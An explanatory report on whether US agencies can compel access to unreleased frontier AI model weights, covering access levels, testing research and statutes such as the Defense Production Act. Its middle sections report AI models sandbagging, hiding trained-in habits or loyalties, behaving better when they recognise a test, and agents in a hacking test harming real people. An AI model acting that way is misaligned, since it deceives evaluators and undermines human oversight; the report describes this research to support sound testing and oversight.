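# Government power to obtain access to unreleased AI model weights

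## Unreleased model weights and who wants to test them

Governments have begun to test the most capable AI models before their developers release them. Some tests need only a chat window, but others need access to the model's inner workings or a complete copy of it, which developers guard closely. A government can request access or compel it with the threat of a penalty or a court order. The United States relies on developers agreeing to give access, while the European Union has had the legal power to demand it since August 2026. Whether a US agency could compel access if a developer refused depends on statutes and constitutional rules that mostly predate the technology.

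### What the weights are

A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to make the model better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The final numbers are called the model's weights, or parameters, and engineers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters. The weights and a fairly short program that multiplies them in the right order make up the whole working model.

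Training a model with 2 trillion parameters would occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 4 terabytes, so a copy fits on one external drive.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and bills often define the category by training computation, with 10^26 operations as the threshold. Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They have query access, which means they send a prompt to the developer's computers, usually through an application programming interface (API), and receive an answer. The developer can filter the prompt and the answer, log both, and close the account. In comments to the Commerce Department on open models, the main distinction that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made was between models with published weights, such as Llama-2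 and Mistral, and models that reach users only through the web or an API (CDT, 2024).

None of those controls apply to someone who holds a copy of the weights. They can run the model as often as they like with nobody watching, read its intermediate calculations, and train it further, which can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Nobody can revoke the copy. This freedom is useful to testers, but it also gives developers a reason to refuse. Hosted deep access is a middle course that lets outsiders examine or modify the model's internals while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. Weight transfer gives the most access because it puts a copy on the government's own machines.

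An unreleased model is one that a developer has trained but not yet offered to the public. It may already be in heavy use, since staff and selected partners often work with a model long before its release.

### Why test before release

Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, changed official thinking in Washington. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web, and it found thousands of serious bugs, some of them decades old. Anthropic gave it to a group of launch partners but did not release it to the public. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing 15 months later to act as gatekeeper for the strongest new models. Over the summer, rogue AI agents breached several companies.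 The government completed its testing plan only weeks later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

The case for testing early is mostly about who gets the capability first. Defenders benefit from a model that finds security holes if they have it for a month before attackers do, whereas releasing it to everyone on the same day favors attackers. A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, but it cannot undo break-ins that have already happened, and it cannot withdraw published weights. The Congressional Research Service similarly says in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review window in the US scheme gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive uses while it is still possible to act on the results.

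Developers run their own tests, but the government's benchmark for hacking ability is classified, so a developer may not be able to run it in house. Commercial models also refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal is weak evidence of what a model could do once someone gets around it. For this reason, The Next Web reports, developers often give government testers versions with reduced safeguards.

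### The agreements with CAISI

Those testers work mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus to standards and national security. The office is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as part of President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). Most writing about its tests uses the older name, CAISI.

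Five US developers have agreements with CAISI, an office at NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in the spring of 2026. By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were never released to the public. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's role is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons. Like anyone else, it can test models with public weights without permission, such as GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026.

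CAISI needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. According to The Next Web, its agreements with developers are not contracts, a company can leave at any time, and the office has no power to issue subpoenas or delay a release. A developer that found a dangerous ability in its own model could lawfully keep the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

It has also become less clear who would examine a model that a developer hands over. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A month later, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) said that the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Trump had meanwhile put the director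 of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Associated Press, 2026). Who examines the model matters to a developer weighing a request, and it matters even more for compelled access, because agencies have different legal powers.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3, which covers unreleased models, directs the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security to build the classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role.

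Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in progress is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners may get the model well before the public does. An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One, in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

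The order never mentions weights, only "access to covered frontier models", which could mean anything from an API account to a full copy.

Developers' lawyers quote section 3(c) of the order, under which nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to section 3 and does not affect powers that an agency gets from elsewhere. Section 5 preserves any authority that the law already grants to an agency, so an agency with its own statutory power to demand a model would keep it. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer could not sue under section 3(c) itself.

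The agencies had 60 days to produce the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 3 August a White House official said it was complete but would not be published. The framework was not classified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," the official said. Outsiders know about its contents from people who attended the White House briefings. According to *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It limits which employees can use a model during the 30 days, and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. Several agencies take part in the review. The storage rule suggests that the drafters expected at least some weight transfers, although the report doesn't specify whose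 storage would be used.

The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the secrecy leaves unsettled, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it. No release had been reported by early December.

### Is it voluntary?

The government presents participation as voluntary. The executive order describes a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as another step in a programme that began with scrapping the previous administration's AI rules. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawyers at WilmerHale also treated participation as voluntary and advised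 developers that they now had to decide whether, when and on what terms to take part.

Critics on the left and right think the framework is mostly no longer voluntary. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls it "voluntary" in name only and cites events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 and previewed it to a small group of partners, saying publicly that the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), had argued from the day of the signing that the order set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval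 regime", and it saw the same two episodes as confirmation.

They have a good case about release. A company that watched a rival lose its product in June would be unlikely to treat a request later that month as optional, and a go-ahead from the White House looks a lot like a permit. The evidence on access is weaker, because none of these episodes shows a developer handing over weights, or any deeper access, because it had to. The pressure could easily extend to access, and in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source told Axios that the whole scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". But a developer could resist that pressure. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as one of the gaps in the order, and the order provides no remedy for it.

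The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for Congress to specify by statute what the government may demand of AI developers. Until Congress does, those limits have to come from general law.

### The example case

Suppose a US agency wants to test an unreleased model of 2 trillion parameters for hacking ability within 30 days. The developer has finished training the model and plans to release it in a little over a month, and its engineers already use it every day. The agency asks for a version without safeguards and, if its tests require it, a copy of the weights. The developer refuses. It may doubt that the government can keep the 4 terabytes of weights, its most valuable property, safe, or it may have fallen out with the administration. Executive Order 14409 does not require it to agree or even to explain its refusal. The question is what the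 law allows the agency to do next.

Four legal ideas do most of the work in answering it.

Federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, so an agency needs a statute to compel access to unreleased weights. An executive order is not enough by itself, because it directs agencies and cannot normally create new duties for a private company. The statute must cover the subject, which here is the hacking risk of a product that has not yet been sold, and authorize a means of access, such as a subpoena or entry to business premises. CAISI has no such power, so the agency in the example would have to be a different one or borrow another's authority.

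The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects companies as well as individuals. Police who want evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge. Regulators often work under looser rules, but their requests must still be limited in scope and relevant to a lawful purpose. A company can generally get precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker rules on the demand before the company can be punished for refusing it. Under a 30-day deadline, this review also causes a serious delay.

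A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it can be property. Unreleased weights fit this definition well, since a rival with a copy would have the product without paying for the training. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes private AI models as protected by a mix of copyright, patents, trade secrets and contracts. Showing a trade secret to someone who must keep it confidential does not end its protection, but a leak can.

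The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The need for a statute or the rule on searches can defeat the agency's demand outright, but a developer that wins a takings claim ordinarily gets money, often long afterwards, and the agency still gets its test. The amount is hard to determine when the developer keeps its own copy and goes on using it. If the weights stay secret, the loss may be close to nothing, but if they leak from a government computer, it could be most of what the model was worth.

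## Choosing how much access a test needs

A hacking test like the one in the example case probably doesn't require the weights. The agency can learn most of what it wants by sending prompts to the right version of the model, and there are several levels of access between that and having a copy on its own machines.

### Seven levels of access

Researchers usually sort access into black-box (prompts in, answers out), white-box (everything inside the model) and grey-box (anything in between). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrowed these terms from software testing. The terms are too coarse for a legal demand, since "grey-box" can mean anything from a few extra numbers with each answer to nearly the whole model. The table splits access into seven levels, with the least intrusive at the top.

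| Level | What a tester can learn | What stays out of reach | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public version | How the product behaves and how easily users get round its safeguards | What the model could do without safeguards | Little that customers won't see anyway |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Abilities that prompts fail to bring out | A more dangerous product, if someone steals or misuses a tester's account |
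| Output probabilities | More exact scores from fewer questions | The same abilities, and anything internal | Clues to the model's size and design |
| Fine-tuning | Suppressed abilities, and whether safeguards survive modification | Why the model behaves as it does | Harmful variants and the data that produced them |
| Hosted deep access | Internal signs of deception or of test recognition | Whatever the developer's interface leaves out | Design details and, with a careless interface, some of the weights |
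| Supervised work on the developer's premises | Nearly anything the developer's own staff could find | Work that needs the tester's own secret tools | Know-how that testers carry away in their heads |
| Weight transfer | Anything the agency has the hardware and skill to try | Training data and history, unless it asks for those too | The whole model |

An unreleased model has no public version, so with ordinary query access, testers send prompts to the version that the developer plans to sell. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the necessary minimum for an audit, because it shows how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But it is a poor guide to danger, because the model refuses harmful requests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026)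 adds that limits on the number of queries can leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. The lowest of its three access levels includes versions without safeguards, the raw chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers), and a switch that turns off the filters on prompts and answers. CAISI often gets versions without safeguards already.

Testers can estimate how often a language model gets a question right from far fewer runs if they can see its output probabilities. The model writes by giving every possible next fragment of text a probability and then picking one, and testers who see only the picks have to ask the same question many times. With enough of the probabilities, however, an outsider may be able to work out details of the model's design, such as the width of its internal layers.

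Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. It changes the weights, but the tester does not need to have them. The tester uploads examples, the developer's computers adjust a copy of the model, and the tester sends prompts to that copy. OpenAI has offered this as a commercial service for GPT-3.5.

Hosted deep access lets testers look inside the model. As a model works through a prompt, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Testers can read these for signs of what the model is representing, or change them and watch the effect. They can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the answer and so speed up the search for dangerous prompts. Building an interface for this is hard. Some outputs that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, might let a tester reconstruct the weights,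 so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for ruling on a developer's objections to particular requests. They also suggest letting testers write their code against a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one.

Testers can also work in a secured room at the developer's offices. This gives them more flexibility than a remote interface without moving the weights. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

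Outside testers have rarely been given the deeper levels of access in the table. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), query access was the most that Google gave any outside tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had yet to try white-box testing on a closed model. If an agency demanded hosted deep access, the developer might therefore have to build the interface first.

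### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues made the general case for giving testers more than the ability to query a model. A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so queries can prove that it does something dangerous but not that it never will. Some of their strongest evidence came from image-recognition systems, and their argument is best treated as preliminary. Later experiments measured what each kind of access adds, which depends heavily on what the tester is looking for.

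A test of hacking or biology capability is meant to find the best that a model can do. Developers sometimes try to remove such abilities, and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how well prompts can recover them. The original model, with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Eight published methods for making a model forget a subject cut the score to between 24% and 32%, roughly what guessing would give. The best prompt-based attacks raised it only to between 27% and 39%. Attacks that altered weights or activations brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%, and 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo even the best forgetting methods. The eighth model stayed at 36%, but it had also largely lost the ability to write fluently.

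By contrast, the original model, which had nothing removed, reached 75% with prompts and 71% with tampering. Fine-tuning therefore seems useful when something has suppressed an ability, but it may add little if the developer provides a version that never had the safeguards. The tested model was 250 times smaller than the one in the example case, so the exact figures may not apply there.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to see whether testers could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. A second team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes (simple detectors that read activations) and classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours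 and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the other models too, so it did not reliably show which models were sandbagging. It is still useful to an agency that only wants to measure a model's best performance. The training example had to come from the same kind of task as the test. The researchers had trained the models directly to sandbag, and they warn that a model that came to sandbag some other way might be easier or harder to unlock.

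A typical hacking test doesn't require a copy of the weights. The model works as an agent, sending commands to a practice network and reading the results until it breaks in or stops, and testers can run all of this through prompts and answers. UK AISI has compared the hacking ability of closed and open-weight models, and estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind.

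Testing whether a model resists misuse after fine-tuning requires fine-tuning it. Researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training steps, but *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for such tests, cites an assessment that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other people attack them. These tests matter most for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, or which customers will be able to fine-tune. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, they mainly show what someone could do with stolen weights.

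The evidence on hidden behaviours gives much weaker support for deep access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then made 16 attempts to identify each model's habit with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised success on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but never matched the best prompting tools. One of them, an adjustment meant to make the model more honest, cut success to 22.3%, partly because the adjusted models reported faults they did not have. On the hardest group, no tool added more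 than 2.1 percentage points.

A developer's lawyer will cite these figures. The agency could reply that the investigator was a small AI model and that skilled people might get better results with the same tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether results on implanted habits carry over to ones that arise naturally, though this doubt also applies to the prompting tools. The most successful tools needed slightly more than a chat window, because they wrote the start of the model's reply or dropped the chat format. A developer can allow this through an API, so it is a modest request.

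Training records are sometimes more useful than any access to the model. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a concealed political loyalty. Their prompting methods found nothing unless the tester already knew whom the loyalty favoured, but screening the training data did pick out planted examples.

The strongest reason to give testers access to a model's internals is that a model may show signs of recognising when it is being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests produces reassuring but worthless results. It might also do badly on purpose in a test of hacking ability to avoid restrictions, as the think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains. A model's chain of thought sometimes shows that it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3.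 When researchers removed the model's written speculation about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary query access does not let a tester edit a model's reasoning like this.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal that it has recognized a test. Anthropic's probes inside Mythos Preview found unwritten test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in arguing for access, but the trend supports its argument. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported from UK AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected.

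It is less clear what testers can prove with access to a model's internals. They can suppress the internal signal for "this is a test" and see whether behaviour gets worse. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), however, the same adjustment may act directly on the model's tendency to refuse, so worse behaviour may be unrelated to test recognition. Strong adjustments can also make a model produce empty or garbled output, as experiments in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) showed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), telling the model whether it was in a test changed its behaviour more than internal adjustments did. An agency can reasonably ask to read activations to study test recognition, but it should expect suggestive results and first try prompts that tell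 the model whether it is being tested.

### The example case

To measure hacking ability, the agency needs a version of the model without safeguards, its raw chain of thought and enough access to run many queries. It also needs the model fine-tuned on some solved exercises to check for hidden ability. The developer can provide all of this from its own computers, where its engineers already use the model every day.

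The alternative is a copy, which can be smaller than the full 4 terabytes. Engineers often run models at one byte per parameter instead of two, which cuts the weights to 2 terabytes, usually with a small loss of quality.

- **Copying.** Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second the copy takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
- **Loading.** The specialised chips that run AI models, called accelerators, must hold the weights in memory. With 192 gigabytes each, 2,000 gigabytes needs 10.4 of them, so at least 11.

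Eleven accelerators could hold the model but would leave only 112 gigabytes for the working memory that conversations take up, and hacking tests involve many long conversations. Accelerators usually come eight to a server, so two servers would be a realistic start. Fine-tuning could take far more. Adjusting every weight with a standard method uses about 12 bytes per parameter, or 24 terabytes in total, which would require 125 accelerators. The agency would almost certainly choose one of the methods that need less memory because they train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

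An agency that obtains the weights may not be able to run the model. The NSA or a national laboratory could probably find 16 accelerators, but a civilian office may have none on a classified network. The agency would also need the developer's code, which may be written for a different make of chip. Casper and colleagues note that engineers can take weeks or months to get the settings for fine-tuning right. Thirty days of access include about 21 working days, and the EU's code of practice for developers treats 20 as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations, so time spent getting the model to work would cut into the testing. The agency could borrow capacity from others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors, because they already have secure facilities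 and technical staff.

In return, the agency would mainly gain control, because the developer could not cut off access, substitute a different version or watch the tests. Watching is the serious problem because the government's benchmark is classified. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep secret. If the developer hosts the test, its computers process the classified questions, and if the agency hosts it, the agency has the weights.

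In principle, the developer could load the weights into a secure enclave and the agency could load its questions, and neither would see what the other had loaded. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and lets someone elsewhere verify which software it is running. Charnock and colleagues doubt that such tools are ready for reliable use at scale. The tools are still too inefficient for very large computations, and enclaves need all the parties online at the same time.

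A cruder solution is a test environment that the developer hosts for the agency alone. The developer would set aside some servers, cut them off from the internet and from its ordinary logging, and let only staff with security clearances run them. The agency would bring its questions in and remove them afterward. Some of the groundwork exists, since NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that the voluntary agreements support testing in classified environments. Preparing this environment might take as long as setting up the agency's own servers, but it would not create a second copy of the weights.

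The test needs containment wherever it runs. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that the institute added before resuming most of the work. An agency that takes the weights becomes responsible for containing the test and takes on the risk that somebody steals the weights.

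The agency therefore has a strong case for being allowed to query and fine-tune the model, and a weaker one for seeing its activations unless the model shows signs of recognising the test. Its best argument for obtaining the weights is that it needs to keep its test questions secret, but a developer can offer a sealed test environment as a good alternative.

### Writing the demand

A narrower demand is easier to defend because it is more likely to pass the relevance test that courts apply to subpoenas and puts fewer of the developer's secrets in dispute. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, rates six kinds of access against seven security risks, from theft of the model to accounts left open after the work ends. It recommends giving testers only the access the job needs,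 for a limited time. Google supported the report, which does not cover testing by government regulators, but an official could still use its ratings as a checklist of the risks each request creates.

Vague wording causes trouble. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* complains that the EU's code asks for "appropriate access" without defining it, although the AI Act itself names some forms of access. A demand should list the functions that the testers will use. For each step up from queries it should also give:

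1. the question that the agency needs to answer;
2. the result at the lower level that left the question open;
3. the evidence that the higher level can answer it;
4. who will have the access, for how long, and what they may take away.

In the example case, the agency might write in its request for fine-tuning: "The version without safeguards scored below the developer's previous model at writing exploits. The agency will fine-tune it on 20 solved exercises, through the developer's own interface, for five working days, because in published trials one worked example restored a hidden ability." To request activations, the agency could cite the runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test, name the detectors it will run on the activations, and agree to take only the scores off-site. To request the weights, it would have to explain why no environment at the developer's site can protect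 the test questions, which machines will hold the copy, and when it will delete the copy.

An agency with a 30-day limit may run out of time if it asks for one level of access at a time. It can instead put every step in one document and make the later ones conditional, for example by requiring the developer to open its fine-tuning interface only if the first scores fall below a stated figure. The developer can then start preparing on the first day, and a judge can review the whole plan at once.

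## Finding a US statute that authorises the demand

A developer can ignore even a carefully written demand if no statute backs it. No federal statute clearly lets an agency test an unreleased AI model against the developer's wishes. The closest is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that might support a modest demand but probably not one for the weights. Several bills would create a clear power, but none had become law by early December 2026.

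### How courts read a stretched claim

The Supreme Court wrote in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A developer breaks no law by missing that deadline unless an act of Congress backs it.

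An agency without a clear power usually looks for an old statute with broad wording. Two lines of Supreme Court cases have made such statutes harder to rely on.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although an agency's view may still persuade them. If an agency issues a rule that the word "information" in an old statute includes model weights, it has to convince the judge that this is the best reading, whereas before 2024 a court might have upheld the rule as reasonable. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can still openly give an official discretion, for example with the word "appropriate", and the judge then checks whether the official stayed within the limits Congress set.

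The major questions doctrine sets a stricter test. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance must show "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of a statute. The Environmental Protection Agency had used a section of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal. The Court was suspicious because the agency had found a large new power in an old, rarely used provision, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar programme. A developer's lawyer could make both points about AI testing, and would cite the pending bills as evidence that Congress has not yet granted the power.

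A rule that every frontier model must pass a government test before release would almost certainly raise a major question, but a single demand to test one model for hacking ability might not. How far the major questions doctrine applies to national security is also unsettled. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the Court had never applied it in that field. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court struck down tariffs that the president had based on emergency powers, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

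### NIST's power over buildings

CAISI cannot get the power to demand weights from its parent agency, NIST, which has no general authority to require anything from an AI developer. NIST's statutes direct it to do research, develop standards and work with industry, and its AI provisions call for a voluntary risk framework. CAISI has no founding statute of its own, and was created by a commerce secretary, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes.

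NIST does have subpoena power when it investigates building failures. After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act (2002), which lets NIST send a team to investigate a building failure that killed many people or could have. The team may enter the site, inspect records and test materials, and the director may subpoena testimony and evidence. This makes it harder to argue that NIST has an implied power over AI, because Congress explicitly granted compulsory power for building failures but not for AI models.

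Some bills would give CAISI a statutory basis without making its tests compulsory. The Washington Examiner reports that a House draft from June 2026 would write the office into law. A Senate bill, S. 3952, would do the same and have the office develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### The Defense Production Act

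The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president steer private industry towards the needs of national defence. Presidents have delegated most of its powers to department heads. Two of these powers might apply to an AI model. Both depend on Congress renewing the act every few years, so an official should first check that they are in force.

Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect a person's records, premises or property. The information must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's discretion, to administer or enforce the DPA itself. The section expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support national defence. The government must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. Wilful refusal is a crime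 punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might worry its executives.

President Biden relied on the DPA in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected their weights, but not to hand the weights over. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the DPA supported it.

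The other power is in Title I, which lets the president require a company to accept defence contracts and perform them ahead of other work. An agency could try to place a priority order for access to the model. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject such an order if it is for something the supplier does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that sells API access to similar models would struggle to reject an order for queries on these grounds, but they fit a demand for unreleased weights well. The Pentagon threatened to use the DPA in its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, but that dispute was about the terms of use for models the Pentagon was already buying.

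In May 2026, while the administration was considering a "review system" for frontier models, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make one compulsory. Ball and Frazier described Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the DPA and were never meant to do much on their own. On their reading, its information power is for finding weak points in supply chains that matter to national readiness for war, so a model with little direct connection to a specific defence effort falls outside that purpose. They recommended voluntary testing by CAISI two or three weeks before release, to give federal cybersecurity officials time to warn and help likely targets.

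A government lawyer could reply that the text of section 705 is broader than that. It covers the inspection of "property", and testing a model is arguably a way of inspecting it. It also gives the president discretion in terms that courts must respect under *Loper Bright*. The DPA's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and a model that can break into power companies or hospitals threatens that infrastructure. AI developers also supply the armed forces, so a test of what their newest model can do might count as a study of industrial capacity.

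Ball and Frazier have the better argument against a general review system, the proposal they addressed, but their argument is weaker against a single, narrow demand. Even then, the agency would have to name the DPA programme that will use the results, such as a study of whether defence contractors' networks could survive an attack by the model. Otherwise, the demand would have nothing to do with administering the DPA.

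A court would probably uphold a demand for the developer's own test results, because the 2023 order offers a precedent and the word "information" clearly covers them. It might uphold a demand to run tests on the developer's computers. It would probably reject a demand for a copy of the weights, since inspecting property normally means examining it, not copying it.

### Other existing powers

The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) only after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Act then lets the president block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and demand records of those transactions. In the example case, a US company is testing its own product on its own computers. The agency could point to the company's foreign shareholders, but owning stock in the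 company is a weak connection to its software.

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take control of communications facilities, or close them, in wartime or under the threat of war. Customers reach a developer's API over such facilities, but control of a network doesn't include the right to test software at the other end. Ball and Frazier briefly dismiss the use of both statutes as a stretched interpretation that courts would be unlikely to accept.

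The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to file special reports and can demand documents when it investigates deceptive or unfair practices, but its responsibilities are consumer protection and competition, which do not cover the hacking ability of an unreleased model. Financial, vehicle and medical-device regulators can examine software in the businesses and products they oversee, but their powers do not cover a general-purpose model until someone uses it in one of those businesses or products.

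### S. 2938, which names the weights

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025 would remove most of this doubt. The bill, S. 2938, would have the secretary of energy set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of "developer" includes a company that has only taken steps to start a training run. The secretary could therefore make a demand long before release.

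Section 4 requires every covered developer to take part in the program and to provide, on request, materials "necessary to carry out" the program. These may include the system's code, its training data, its "model weights or other adjustable parameters" and details of its design. A developer that does not comply may not deploy the system, and deployment includes giving anyone outside the company access to it. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

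This wording would easily satisfy the major questions doctrine on access. The developer in the example case could still argue that the demand is not "necessary", since a hacking test can run on the developer's own computers.

The bill does not specify how a developer can contest a request before the fines begin, how the Energy Department must store weights, or when it must delete them. It directs the department to arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible, but does not specify whether the outside assessors could receive the weights. It sets no deadline for a test. The ban on deployment applies only to developers that do not cooperate, so a developer that hands everything over could release a model that had alarming test results.

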